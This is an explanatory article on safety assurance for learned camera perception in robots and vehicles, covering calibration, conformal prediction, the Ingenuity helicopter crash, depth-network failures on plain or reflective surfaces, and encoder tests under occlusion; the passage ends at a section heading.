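# Safety assurance of learned visual perception for robots and autonomous vehicles under occlusion, low texture and distribution shift

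## How a camera image becomes a control decision, and what a guarantee about it means

Safety assurance of learned visual perception concerns the grounds for trusting robots and vehicles that steer by camera images when a neural network interprets those images and sometimes gets them wrong. A neural network is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers train it by running it on example images and adjusting the parameters until its outputs come close to the right answers. Because nobody writes down the rule that turns pixels into "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead", engineers can't check it line by line as they would ordinary code. They need other grounds for trust, such as a proof that the controller tolerates a certain amount of error, or statistics on images kept out of training.

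The first death involving an assisted driving system occurred in May 2016, after the perception software confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, argued that the system might have made a better decision if it had been able to assign high uncertainty to that output. This is plausible, but a learned system also produces the uncertainty estimate, which can be as wrong as the detection it accompanies.

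### From pixels to wheel speeds

A small wheeled robot is crossing an office towards a door. Its camera produces an image of 640 by 480 pixels, which first goes into a visual encoder, a network that turns images into numerical features for other modules to use. Meta's DINOv3 is a current example. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) describes three versions, which all cut the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and output a list of numbers for each patch. Each list has 384, 768 or 1,024 numbers, depending on the version. The office image becomes a grid of 40 by 30 patches, so the encoder outputs 1,200 lists.

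A task module, usually a much smaller network trained for one job, converts these lists into quantities a controller can use, such as boxes around obstacles or the robot's own position and heading. Control engineers call these quantities the state. A planner merges the newest boxes with earlier ones into a map and picks a path through the free space, and a controller converts the path into wheel speeds. The camera moves with the robot, so the next image depends on what the robot just did. Engineers call this closed-loop operation, as opposed to scoring a network on recorded images.

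The weak point is the handoff from the task module to the planner. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the planner computes collision-free paths on the assumption that perception is accurate. A controller that plans as if the perceived state were exact is called a certainty-equivalent controller. If the task module places a chair 30 centimetres too far to the left, a path that is collision-free on the map may still run through the actual chair. The planner receives only the boxes, so nothing later in the chain corrects the mistake.

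Real systems do not always have these boundaries between stages. The robot used by Dixit and colleagues had a single network that turned sensor data directly into three-dimensional boxes. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) treated everything between image and motor command as one black box. The boundaries are useful for assurance because a limit on perception error must apply to some intermediate quantity, measured in metres or degrees.

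"Pretrained" means that the encoder was trained on a large, general image collection before the robot's builders used it. The encoder CLIP learned from images with captions. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone through self-supervised learning, in which the training task comes from the images themselves, such as filling in a blanked-out region. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a network with 7 billion parameters this way and then compressed it into smaller versions.

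Engineers reuse such encoders mainly because labelled images from their own robot are scarce and expensive. Reuse can also reduce computation. If the encoder is frozen, meaning that its parameters no longer change, the obstacle detector, depth estimator and localiser can all use the output of one pass over the image. Siméoni and colleagues call this saving essential on small on-board computers. They also describe self-supervised models as robust to shifts in their input, but this is a general tendency and does not limit the error for any particular image. A fault in a shared encoder also reaches every module that uses its output.

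### Hidden objects, blank surfaces and three kinds of shift

Occlusion occurs when something blocks the camera's view of part or all of an object or scene. The image has no pixels of the hidden part, so the task module's output about that part comes from regularities in its training data. Farid and colleagues show an extreme case with a drone that flies using a first-person depth image. Several obstacles are hidden behind others, and the control policy steers the drone into them.

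A surface has low texture when its brightness varies too little for points on it to be told apart or tracked. Many methods for estimating depth or motion match points between images, and a white wall has no distinct points to match. Kendall and Gal give a featureless wall as an example of an input for which a depth network should output very high uncertainty. The Mars helicopter Ingenuity had the same difficulty over plain sand before the crash that ended its flights.

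Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or calibrated a system and those in which it operates. The term covers three situations that call for different remedies:

- Changed image quality. The corridor is the same, but the lens is dirty, the sun is low or fog has come in.
- A new environment. The images are clean, but they show rooms, furniture or road layouts that were absent from the data.
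- New viewpoints caused by the robot's own actions. Room and light are unchanged, but the robot has driven to places from which nobody collected images.

The viewpoint shift is the least obvious of these. Dixit and colleagues call it closed-loop distribution shift and show that it is circular. Suppose engineers let the robot drive, record images along its paths, measure the perception errors and add a safety margin to every obstacle. The margin changes the planner's paths, so the robot now views the chairs from positions where the errors were not measured. Measuring again on the new paths changes the margin, which changes the paths again. Recording in more rooms fixes the shift to a new environment, but it does not fix the viewpoint shift as long as the recordings follow the old controller's routes.

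### Noise, ignorance and calibration

An output can be uncertain because of noise inherent in the observations (aleatoric uncertainty) or because of gaps in what the model has learned, which enough data would remove (epistemic uncertainty). Kendall and Gal brought these terms from statistics into computer vision. By these definitions, uncertainty about the distance to a blank wall is largely aleatoric, because the image lacks the information needed to determine the distance, and training on more photographs of blank walls would not supply it. Uncertainty about an oddly shaped trailer is epistemic, because training on enough images of such trailers would remove it.

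Their method estimates both. For the noise, the network outputs for each pixel a depth estimate ŷ and a second number s, the logarithm of the variance it assigns to that estimate. Training then minimises, averaged over pixels,

½ · exp(−s) · (y − ŷ)² + ½ · s,

where y is the true depth. A large s discounts the squared error but costs something through the last term, so the minimum lies at a large s where errors tend to be large and a small s elsewhere. No one has to label images with their uncertainty. For the ignorance, they run the same image through the network many times, randomly switching off parts of it on each run, and take the spread of the resulting depths. They conclude that noise estimates alone cannot identify images unlike the training data.

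The division between noise and ignorance is not clean. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a counterexample in which every training point comes from one region, where the labels are coin flips, while the question concerns a second region, where a hidden bit fixes the label. No amount of data from the first region reduces the uncertainty about the second, yet a single observation there removes it. Similarly, another million daytime driving images may not reduce the uncertainty about night scenes. Young also proves, for idealised training regimes, that disagreement among several separately trained networks, a popular measure of ignorance, can fall to zero while the ignorance remains. These are theorems about simple constructions and not measurements on road scenes, but there is practical evidence in the same direction. *Position* (2025), a paper on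 uncertainty in language-model agents, cites results from networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection in which noise estimates and ignorance estimates did about equally well both at flagging unfamiliar images and at predicting disagreement among human labellers. An engineer therefore cannot rely on a figure labelled "epistemic" to flag unfamiliar scenes without testing whether it does.

Whatever its origin, a stated uncertainty is useful to a planner only if it matches how often errors occur. This match is called calibration, and it differs from accuracy, which is how often the outputs are right. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) defines a model as well calibrated if its accuracy at each confidence level equals that confidence, so that about 90 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.9 are correct. For object detectors, *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*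 (2020) replaces accuracy with precision, the share of reported objects that are really there.

An invented example shows how the two come apart. A pedestrian detector reports 1,000 pedestrians, each with confidence 0.99.

| | Reported | Correct | Stated confidence | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In plain view | 800 | 792 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Partly hidden | 200 | 108 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
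| All | 1,000 | 900 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Nine reports in ten are correct, but a planner that relies on the stated confidence of 0.99 will allow for 10 false reports in 1,000 when there are actually 100. A detector that was right only 70% of the time and reported a confidence of 0.70 would be less accurate but perfectly calibrated. Relabeling every 0.99 as 0.90 would make the overall confidence match the overall accuracy, but the accuracy in each row of the table would stay the same. The detector would then be underconfident about pedestrians in plain view and still badly overconfident about partly hidden ones.

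Real detectors have shown similar unevenness. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) examined a widely used detector, Faster R-CNN, on pedestrians in the COCO image collection. The detector was overconfident at every confidence level, and more so towards the edges of the image. Standard recalibration helped considerably, and recalibration that accounted for position helped slightly more. Recalibration cannot help with pedestrians the detector misses altogether, because they have no confidence score to correct.

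### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses errors on held-out data to set a bound with a chosen coverage, whether or not the network's own confidence is right. Coverage is the fraction of cases in which the true value lies inside the bound. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a network that estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle.

1. Set aside n labelled images that played no part in training. These form the calibration set.
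2. For each of them, compute the absolute difference between the estimated and the true distance.
3. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a tolerated miss rate α and take the error with rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error q.
5. For every new image, output the estimate plus or minus q.

Suppose n is 99 and the target is 90% coverage, so α is 0.1. The rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, and the bound is the 90th smallest of the 99 errors. If that error is 40 centimetres, an estimate of 2.0 metres becomes the interval from 1.6 to 2.4 metres, and a cautious planner uses 1.6 metres.

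To prove this, we sort the new image's unknown error together with the 99 known ones. If nothing distinguishes the new image from the others, its error is equally likely to occupy any of the 100 places. It stays within q exactly when it lands in one of the first 90, so the probability is 90 in 100 (ties can only raise it). The proof assumes nothing about how the network works or the shape of the error distribution. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, stress that the guarantee holds even for an arbitrarily bad model, though its intervals will be too wide to be useful.

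The rank formula requires at least 9 calibration examples for 90% coverage, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. With fewer, the required rank exceeds n and the only valid bound is infinite. The bound q also doesn't limit the size of the errors that exceed it. The nine errors ranked above the 90th could be 45 centimetres or 20 metres, and q would be the same.

The procedure above gives every image the same margin, whether it shows a bright hallway or a blank wall. A variant divides each calibration error by an uncertainty estimate u for that image, finds the ranked value q of these ratios, and outputs the perception estimate plus or minus q times u. The coverage guarantee is unchanged. If u is informative, the margin widens where errors are large, so even a poorly calibrated uncertainty estimate can be useful.

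The condition that "nothing distinguishes the new image" is called exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines it as the joint distribution of the examples staying the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one fixed source satisfy it. An informal check is to imagine the new image shuffled in among the calibration images and ask whether you could pick it out other than by luck. If it is the only foggy one, the assumption has failed and the proof no longer applies. Each of the three shifts can break exchangeability in this way.

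Video is also a problem because neighbouring frames resemble one another, so 99 frames from one drive are far from 99 independent examples. High coverage per image also doesn't ensure a journey without misses. With 99.9% coverage per image and independent misses, a robot processing 1,000 images has about a 63% chance of at least one miss. Farid and colleagues avoid both problems by treating a whole run in one environment as a single data point. Runs in independently drawn environments are independent of each other, even though the states within each run are not. Conformal guarantees for a moving robot also rely on treating each run as one data point.

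### What the 90% is an average over

The 90% guarantee is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, including drawing the calibration set. If someone repeatedly collected 99 fresh examples, computed q from them and tested it on one new image, 90% of the tests would succeed in the long run. A robot builder collects only one calibration set and ships one q, whose true coverage may be higher or lower than 90%.

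For a fixed calibration set, coverage is the share of all future errors that fall below q, and its distribution across calibration sets is known exactly. Only the ranks of the errors matter, so one can treat the errors as uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. Coverage then has the distribution of the 90th smallest of 99 such numbers, which is a Beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates give its mean, 0.90, and its variance, α(1−α)/(n+2), which implies a standard deviation of about 0.03. Under this distribution, about 46% of calibration sets produce a bound whose true coverage is below 90%, and about 6% produce one below 85%. The builder cannot tell from the 99 errors alone whether their set is one of these.

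With more calibration data, coverage varies less from one calibration set to another. With 1,000 examples, according to Angelopoulos and Bates, it typically lies between 88% and 92%. Alternatively, the builder can use a wider margin to be more certain of the coverage. If the builder takes the 95th smallest of the 99 errors instead of the 90th, true coverage follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution, and about 97% of calibration sets give true coverage of at least 90%. This guarantee involves two probabilities, one for the calibration set and one for the new image, and Dixit and colleagues state theirs in this form. It needs a stronger assumption than the guarantee about average coverage. The examples must be independent draws from one distribution, because exchangeability alone does not ensure that a calibration set resembles future data.

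The 90% is also an average over kinds of image, and enlarging the calibration set doesn't change that. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which nine people in ten belong to group A and the rest to group B. A method that always covers group A and never covers group B has 90% coverage. If group B were partly hidden pedestrians, the method would fail on every one of them and still reach 90%. Coverage for every possible input separately is unattainable without further assumptions. A method can achieve coverage for a few named groups if each is calibrated on its own examples, but the system must then recognise at run time which group an image belongs to. This is hard under occlusion, because a completely hidden object gives no sign that the image belongs in the difficult group.

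### Always, usually, so far

The same 99 errors can support three quite different sentences. Say the largest is 1.3 metres.

A worst-case bound is a claim that the error never exceeds a fixed limit, such as 1.3 metres. Control theorists like such bounds because they can use them to prove that a robot stays safe at every moment, as long as the errors stay within the limit. Even if the proof is correct, the errors may exceed the limit. If the limit is the largest of 99 measured errors and all the errors are exchangeable, the next one exceeds it with probability up to 1 in 100, which is not reassuring for a camera taking 30 images a second. Farid and colleagues object that explicit limits are often unrealistic for real environments. The objection has merit when the limit comes from data, but a limit that follows from physics or geometry, such as one set by a sensor's resolution, is better justified.

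"The error stays within 40 centimetres with probability 90%" is a statistical bound. It is also proved, but it rests on an assumption about sampling rather than about the size of errors, and it allows for a share of misses. Such bounds can come from conformal prediction or from PAC-Bayes theory, which Farid and colleagues use. PAC-Bayes theory limits the expected error rate on new environments to the rate observed in training plus a penalty that shrinks as the number of training environments grows.

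"Ninety of the 99 errors were within 40 centimetres" is an empirical result. It requires no assumptions, but it describes only those 99 images. Much of the evidence about robots and vehicles has this form, often as a count of runs without a collision. A hundred runs without a collision are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true collision rate of nearly 3%, and even that figure is based on the assumption that future runs will resemble those hundred.

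None of the three sentences is about collisions. Turning a bound on perception error into a bound on accidents also requires showing that the planner leaves enough room for the error and that the robot can brake or turn in time. Dixit and colleagues make that step by assuming, among other things, that the robot's state is known and that the obstacles do not move.

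## The Mars helicopter crash and visual estimation on plain surfaces

Dixit and colleagues could assume that their robot's position and speed were known, but NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity had to estimate its own in flight, partly from pictures of the ground. On 18 January 2024, at the end of its 72nd flight, it landed on a sand ripple while moving sideways too fast, and its rotor blades broke. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built the helicopter, thinks the most likely cause was that the sand had too little texture for the navigation system to use.

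### Flights 70 to 72

Ingenuity's navigation camera pointed straight down. According to NASA, the software predicted where surface features from earlier images, such as rocks and ripples, should appear in the new one. It then used the differences between predicted and actual locations to correct its estimates of position, velocity and attitude. A Kalman filter, which weights each measurement by its stated uncertainty, combined the camera's results with data from motion sensors and an altimeter, according to *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed with the Real-time Mode-aware Dataflow* (2025). This was a classical algorithm, with steps specified by engineers and no learned encoder.

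The helicopter needed an altimeter because a camera measures angles, not distances. A pebble that drifts across the image may be close and passing slowly, or far away and passing fast. The height above ground distinguishes the two cases, as long as the ground is flat. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the helicopter was designed for flat, pebbly terrain, which was adequate for the five test flights originally planned. By Flight 72 it was among steep sand ripples with few features. Engineers already knew that sand made visual navigation difficult. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) describes parts of the plain explored by the rover Opportunity where usable texture was nearly impossible to find.

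The first warning came on 22 December 2023, when Flight 70 crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand that Ingenuity had ever flown over, according to JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024). The project's chief engineer, Travis Brown, later said in a briefing reported by SpaceNews that the navigation system was "starting to struggle", but that its performance was still within the range seen on earlier flights. Flight 71 should have lasted 125 seconds and covered 358 metres. It ended after 35 seconds and 71 metres, when trouble with visual navigation triggered an emergency landing, Digital Trends reported. The helicopter touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times the speed it was designed for, and appeared undamaged.

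The software had therefore reacted to the problem on Flight 71, but the helicopter still landed hard. A car can stop when its perception fails, but a helicopter has to land, and landing gently requires the speed estimate that has just become unreliable.

Flight 72 was a short vertical hop to check the helicopter's systems and photograph the area. It climbed to 12 metres, hovered, and began its descent 19 seconds after take-off. Flight data show that at around 20 seconds the navigation system could not find enough surface features to track. By 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating. In the most likely sequence, according to JPL's *Ingenuity's Hard Landing* (2024), it struck the slope of a ripple at high horizontal speed, which made it pitch and roll abruptly. This overloaded the fast-turning blades, and all four snapped about a third of the way from the tip.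 Vibration then tore off the rest of one blade, and the surge in power demand cut communications.

Some parts of this explanation have better support than others. The evidence for the shortage of features comes from flight data, while the sideways speed is inferred from photographs of the disturbed sand. The investigators are least sure about when and why the blades broke. SpaceNews reported that fatigue or hidden damage from Flight 71 could have broken them just before touchdown rather than just after. The slope may also have contributed. Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, told CBS News that it was probably the steepest the helicopter had ever landed on.

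Without vision, a helicopter's velocity estimate can drift substantially within seconds. Motion sensors measure acceleration, and the software must subtract gravity from it. In a rough calculation, if the attitude estimate is wrong by one degree, the software counts about 0.065 m/s² of Martian gravity as sideways acceleration. Over 12 seconds, this produces a velocity error of nearly 0.8 m/s, while the design value implied by the Flight 71 figures is about 0.5 m/s. It is unknown whether Ingenuity's attitude estimate was off by that much.

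### Why tracking needs texture

Most trackers follow small patches of the image from one frame to the next. A common method is Kanade–Lucas–Tomasi tracking, which *Towards Robust Monocular Visual Odometry for Flying Robots on Planetary Missions* (2021) found to balance robustness, accuracy and computational load well. It uses the brightness gradient at each pixel of the patch, where Ix is the change in brightness per pixel to the right and Iy is the change per pixel downwards. If the patch moves by a small amount (u, v), the brightness at a fixed pixel changes by about −(Ix·u + Iy·v). The tracker uses least squares to find the u and v that best fit the changes observed across the patch between the two frames.

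How well this works depends on a 2 × 2 matrix G, which sums products of gradients over the patch:

G = [ ΣIx²  ΣIxIy ; ΣIxIy  ΣIy² ]

G has two eigenvalues. The larger is the total squared gradient along the direction in which brightness varies most, and the smaller, λ, is the total along the perpendicular direction, in which it varies least. A shift of δ pixels along that weak direction changes the patch's brightness by a total squared amount of λδ². If the brightness differences contain independent noise with standard deviation σ, the error of the estimated shift in that direction has standard deviation

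σ / √λ.

A pebble casts shadows on several sides, so both eigenvalues are large. A straight ripple crest has one large and one small eigenvalue, because the patch looks almost the same when it is moved along the crest. On smooth sand both are small. A patch is usable only if its smaller eigenvalue is large enough, because the helicopter can drift in any direction.

Suppose an illustrative patch has 100 pixels and noise of 2 grey levels. If brightness changes by about 2 grey levels per pixel even in the weak direction, λ is 400 and the error is 2/√400 = 0.1 pixel. If it changes by only 0.1 grey level per pixel, λ is 1 and the error is 2 pixels. For a camera 12 metres above the ground, with a focal length of 400 pixels and 30 frames a second (round numbers, not Ingenuity's specifications), one pixel covers 12/400 = 0.03 metres of ground, so an error of one pixel per frame becomes a velocity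 error of 0.9 m/s.

| Smaller eigenvalue λ | Error in pixels | Speed error from one patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 0.1 | 0.09 m/s |
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.36 m/s |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 m/s |

If the errors are independent, averaging over 13 patches of the worst kind would reduce the error from 1.8 m/s to 0.5 m/s. In practice the gain is smaller, because the formula holds only for small shifts, and a tracker that is two pixels off may lock on to the wrong spot. Noise also creates gradients, so a program that computes G from the raw pixels of a blank patch can get an eigenvalue far above 1 and will then understate its error. Trackers commonly discard patches whose smaller eigenvalue is below a threshold. This excludes bad measurements, but over plain ground it leaves few patches or none, which would look much like what JPL saw in the flight data.

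This argument applies to any method of matching, including a neural network. If two different shifts produce patches that differ by less than the noise, the network cannot use those pixels alone to tell which shift occurred. It can only do better by using information from outside the patch, such as the edges of a wall, or a regularity learned from its training data, such as that walls are flat.

### Judging distance from a single image

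Learned models use such outside information in different ways. A matching network finds which parts of two or more images show the same physical point, so it has the same problem as the tracker. A monocular depth network infers distance from context in a single image, such as perspective or the familiar size of a chair. It doesn't need to match points, so a blank wall is not an obstacle in itself, but its estimates may be wrong when the image contains too little context.

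Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What the Averages Hide*, tested this with 11 networks that estimate distances in metres from a single image. Ten are built on DINOv2 or DINOv3 encoders. For the most direct comparison, they used recordings in which a robot arm carried a camera along the same path twice, once past a table with objects on it and once past the same table empty. The recordings give 371 pairs of images with identical viewpoint and background. A network failed on an image if its estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance for fewer than half of the pixels. When given the camera's true optical parameters, the networks failed on an average of 49% of the empty-table images and 30% of those with objects.

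The networks mostly got the shape of the scene right but its overall size wrong. Across the study's seven benchmarks, multiplying every distance in the image by a single ideal correction factor eliminated 98.3% of failures. Adding objects reduced this scale error for 10 of the 11 networks. It did so even when Jiang and colleagues computed the factor from background pixels alone, so the objects also helped the networks place the wall behind them. However, the pairs come from only six scenes, and one scene showed the opposite effect (one-sided p = 0.03). The objects also added texture and edges, so the test cannot separate the effect of familiar size from that of visual detail.

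A second comparison suggests that detail alone is not enough. Jiang and colleagues used recordings of flat and zigzag boards, either plain or covered with printed posters, at about 1 and 2 metres. The posters would be ideal for a tracker, but the monocular networks had a larger scale error with the print in 41 of 44 combinations of network and board. All 11 networks judged every printed board too close, typically by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, while most judged three of the four plain boards too far away. In an ordinary office, filmed with the same camera, the same networks put 84 to 96% of pixels within the factor of 1.25, so the camera was not the cause. The plain and printed boards were filmed in separate recordings with different camera paths, so the link between print and larger error is a correlation, not proof that print causes the error.

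A print can be any size, which may be why it misleads the network. A blank wall gives no clue to its distance either, so the network's estimate defaults to what was typical in training. Overestimating distance is the dangerous error for a robot, and on the table images that most networks failed, 99.5% of the failures were overestimates. All 11 networks failed on ten table images, none of which contained objects, and on these the network MoGe-2 put the scene 1.6 to 4 times too far away. In principle, one known length would correct the distances across the whole image, and an altimeter like Ingenuity's can supply it. This would not have saved Ingenuity, which had a measurement of its height but not of its sideways motion.

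The networks also tended to make similar errors on the same recordings. On the boards, the choice of recording explained 84% of the variation in scale error, and the choice of network only 7%. DepthVLM, the only network without a DINO encoder, misjudged the printed boards in the same direction as the others, so the shared encoders may not fully explain the similarity. Whatever the cause, a second monocular network is a poor check on the first when the scene is plain.

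The results in *Plausible Is Not Proven* (Ali, Rayyan and colleagues, 2026) seem to contradict this, but its scoring removed the kind of error that dominated in the other study, by first fitting the scale and offset of each prediction to the measured depth. In a standard set of indoor photographs, pixels on walls and ceilings failed only 0.44 times as often as other labelled pixels for Depth Anything V2 Small, a depth network built on DINOv2, and 0.87 times as often for an older network, DPT-Hybrid. The photographs also show rooms where walls meet floors and furniture. Together, the two studies indicate that a network can recover a plain wall as a plane but still put it at the wrong distance when little else is in view.

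Even the claim that missing texture causes the remaining errors is weakly supported. An automatic labelling rule attributed 65% of the pixels in Depth Anything V2 Small's failing regions to textureless surfaces. Its labels agreed with the wall and ceiling annotations barely better than chance, although they agreed better with five human raters. When Ali and colleagues added artificial texture to such regions, the error did not reliably fall. Missing texture may still be a cause, since the added texture may lack the kind of detail a network uses, but these results are a reason not to assume that low texture caused a failure just because the patch looks blank.

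### Glass and mirrors

A mirror or a window has plenty of texture in the image, but the texture belongs to other objects. A tracker will follow a reflection well and report the motion of something that is not where it appears to be. The eigenvalue test does not reject these features, because their gradients are strong.

Monocular networks also do badly here. In the same indoor photographs, pixels on reflective classes such as mirrors and windows failed 10.6 times as often as other labelled pixels for Depth Anything V2 Small, and 3.2 times as often for DPT-Hybrid. Part of this may be error in the reference, since depth sensors also have trouble with these materials. For transparent objects, they can return no reading or the distance of whatever is behind, as *When Depth Lies* (2026) explains. Ali and colleagues therefore also used computer-generated rooms, where the true depth is known exactly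 and the glossy component of the light can be removed. Removing it reduced the error more in regions with more glossy light. The correlation was modest, at −0.26, but sensor error cannot explain it.

### Matching networks and their confidence

COLMAP, a widely used classical program, reconstructs scenes by matching points across photographs. It can fail on low-texture, shiny or repetitive surfaces, in which case it does not place the camera or leaves a hole in the model. *Can These Views Be One Scene?* (2026) counts the visibility of these failures as an advantage. Learned networks, by contrast, may return a complete surface whatever the input. The paper also identifies a weakness in using DINOv2 features for matching, because regions that look alike have similar features even when they come from different scenes and cannot be the same physical point. This is a handicap on a blank wall, where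 every patch resembles its neighbours. A feature that reliably marks a patch as "wall" helps a depth network infer a plane, but it does not help determine how far the camera has moved along that plane.

Networks that reconstruct a scene from several images in one pass, such as DUSt3R, MASt3R and VGGT, combine matching with context, so they might cope better with plain surfaces. Some of the published evidence for this is pictures. *VGGT-Prime* (2026) shows more complete reconstructions of a car door and a toy against a smooth carpet than competing networks produced, but these are selected examples, not error rates.

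The confidence value C that these networks output for every pixel is better documented. The DUSt3R family learns C much as Kendall and Gal's network learns its noise estimate, by minimising the sum of C·e − α·log C over all pixels, where e is each pixel's error and α is a constant. After training, α/C should equal the average error of training pixels that the network represents similarly. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does for seven networks on 13 datasets.

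Confidence tended to fall where error rose. Within an image, the median rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. This relationship was not dependable, because in half of the 168 combinations of network, dataset and output type, the correlation was negative on more than 8% of images. The networks were worse at predicting the size of the error. In the median case the actual error differed from the predicted error by a factor of 2.4, and outside the training conditions the actual error was usually the larger of the two. Ranges that should have contained 90% of errors contained 71% for DUSt3R and 29% for MASt3R.

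MASt3R's overconfidence also increased with its stated confidence. For the pixels to which it assigned the highest confidence, the error was typically 15 times the stated uncertainty. A Kalman filter weights measurements by the inverse square of their uncertainty, so a filter that used these values without correction would give those pixels more than 200 times the weight they should have.

These figures pool textured and plain surfaces, so they do not show that confidence is lower on blank walls in particular. The two studies of monocular networks evaluated the depth maps but not any accompanying confidence estimates. A blank wall is a hard case for the training formula because α/C reflects how well the network estimated such walls in training. If most of those walls had furniture in front of them, the network can be confident about a bare wall for reasons that no longer apply.

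Deng and colleagues partly corrected the problem without retraining by fitting two constants that convert confidence into error. When they fitted the constants on other datasets, the median discrepancy fell from a factor of 2.4 to 1.35. Fitting them on the same dataset brought coverage across the dataset to its target, but coverage was still more than five percentage points off in two thirds of new scenes. The only correction that worked for individual scenes used each scene's true depth, which a robot does not have in operation.

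## Tests of pretrained encoders on partly hidden objects

A robot arm that has to grasp a drill needs to know which way the drill is turned, even when a box hides most of it. In *PoseBench*, Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026) tested how much pretrained encoders reveal about an object's orientation, comparing 31 networks from ten families, including DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP. Almost none of these families use orientation labels in training, so any information about orientation in their features is a by-product.

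### A retrieval test for orientation

The benchmark has 125 objects, from toys to industrial parts. Each object comes with 162 computer-rendered images from known viewpoints, called templates. Given another image of the object, the test is to find the templates in which it has the most similar orientation:

1. Crop the image around the object and compute its patch features with the frozen encoder.
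2. Use the object's true outline, supplied with the data, to discard patches that show something else.
3. For each remaining patch, find the most similar patch in a template. Ignore matches with a similarity below 0.5 and average the rest.
4. Rank the 162 templates by this average.

Yeasmin and colleagues then smooth the ranking slightly by blending each template's value with those of the templates closest to it in orientation. The scores below include this step.

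A template that is off by an angle θ gets a relevance of 1 − θ/180°. For symmetrical objects, θ is the smallest angle that fits. The score, nDCG@5, adds up the relevance of the five top-ranked templates, with less weight for lower ranks, and divides the sum by the best one possible:

nDCG@5 = [ Σ relᵢ / log₂(i+1) ] / [ the same sum for the five best templates ], with i from 1 to 5.

If the five best templates are all 18° off, each has a relevance of 0.9, and an encoder that retrieves these five scores 1. An encoder that ranks a template from the opposite side first, 180° off, followed by four of the good ones, scores 0.66. The same mistake in fifth place gives 0.87. Five templates that are all about 73° off would also score 0.66, so the score alone doesn't distinguish an encoder that is moderately wrong throughout from one that is right except for a reversed first choice.

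Even a useless encoder scores above zero. If an object's orientation is completely random, a template picked at random is about 126° off on average, which gives a relevance of 0.30. Symmetry and dividing by the best possible sum can only raise the score.

### From rendered images to photographs

Each test image is either a template, which is compared with the other 161 templates of the same object, or one of 20,042 photographs. The table gives results for six families, using features from each network's last layer. MAE learned by reconstructing missing parts of images, while the supervised ViT and DeiT III learned from labelled photographs.

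| Encoder family | Rendered images | Photographs | Relative loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | 0.932 | 0.736 | 21.0% |
| MAE | 0.925 | 0.713 | 23.0% |
| DINOv3 | 0.912 | 0.692 | 24.1% |
| CLIP | 0.904 | 0.634 | 29.8% |
| Supervised ViT | 0.841 | 0.571 | 32.1% |
| DeiT III | 0.879 | 0.524 | 40.4% |

The photographs also add real lighting, sensor noise and cluttered backgrounds, so occlusion explains only part of the loss. The loss is also more serious than it looks from the scores. On average across the benchmark, 6% of the top five templates were more than 90° off for rendered images, compared with 43% for photographs. A gripper that relied on one of these templates would approach the drill from the wrong side.

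The order of the families is only partly reliable. The 95% intervals for absolute loss overlap for DINOv2 (0.170 to 0.221) and DINOv3 (0.199 to 0.242), and CLIP's interval (0.243 to 0.297) lies just above both. When Yeasmin and colleagues measured loss by the rank of the correct templates, MAE lost less than DINOv2. The networks also differ in training data, computing budget and image augmentation, so the comparison cannot show whether the training method caused the differences.

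Larger networks didn't do much better. At their best layers, the smallest DINOv3 (21 million parameters) scored 0.777 on photographs and the largest DINOv2 (1.1 billion) scored 0.771, a difference that is not statistically significant. The best layer was usually near the middle of the network for rendered images and usually deeper for photographs, so an engineer who chose the layer in simulation would often choose the wrong one for the real robot.

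### Less than a quarter visible

Yeasmin and colleagues also grouped the photographs by how much of the object's surface was visible. Among the encoders that scored well with the object in full view, DINOv2's score fell the least when less than a quarter was visible. Scores fell the most for the supervised ViT and for BEiT, which, like MAE, is trained by reconstruction. DINOv3, CLIP and MAE were in between.

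DeiT III scored only 0.53 to 0.57 at every level of visibility. Its score barely fell under occlusion because it recovered so little about orientation even from an unobstructed photograph, which Yeasmin and colleagues call a floor effect. Anyone who selected an encoder by the smallest drop under occlusion would pick DeiT III, so the comparison also has to include the scores themselves.

The smoothing step helps when the wrong templates are close to the right ones in orientation, because the neighbouring templates then improve the ranking. When the object was mostly visible, smoothing improved the result in 72% of cases. When less than a quarter was visible, it helped in 53% and made things worse in 41%. This suggests that errors under heavy occlusion tend to be scattered across orientations rather than near misses. A planner can allow for near misses with a safety margin of a few degrees,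 but no reasonable margin is enough when the estimated orientation could be wrong by almost any angle.

### Occluders pasted onto photographs

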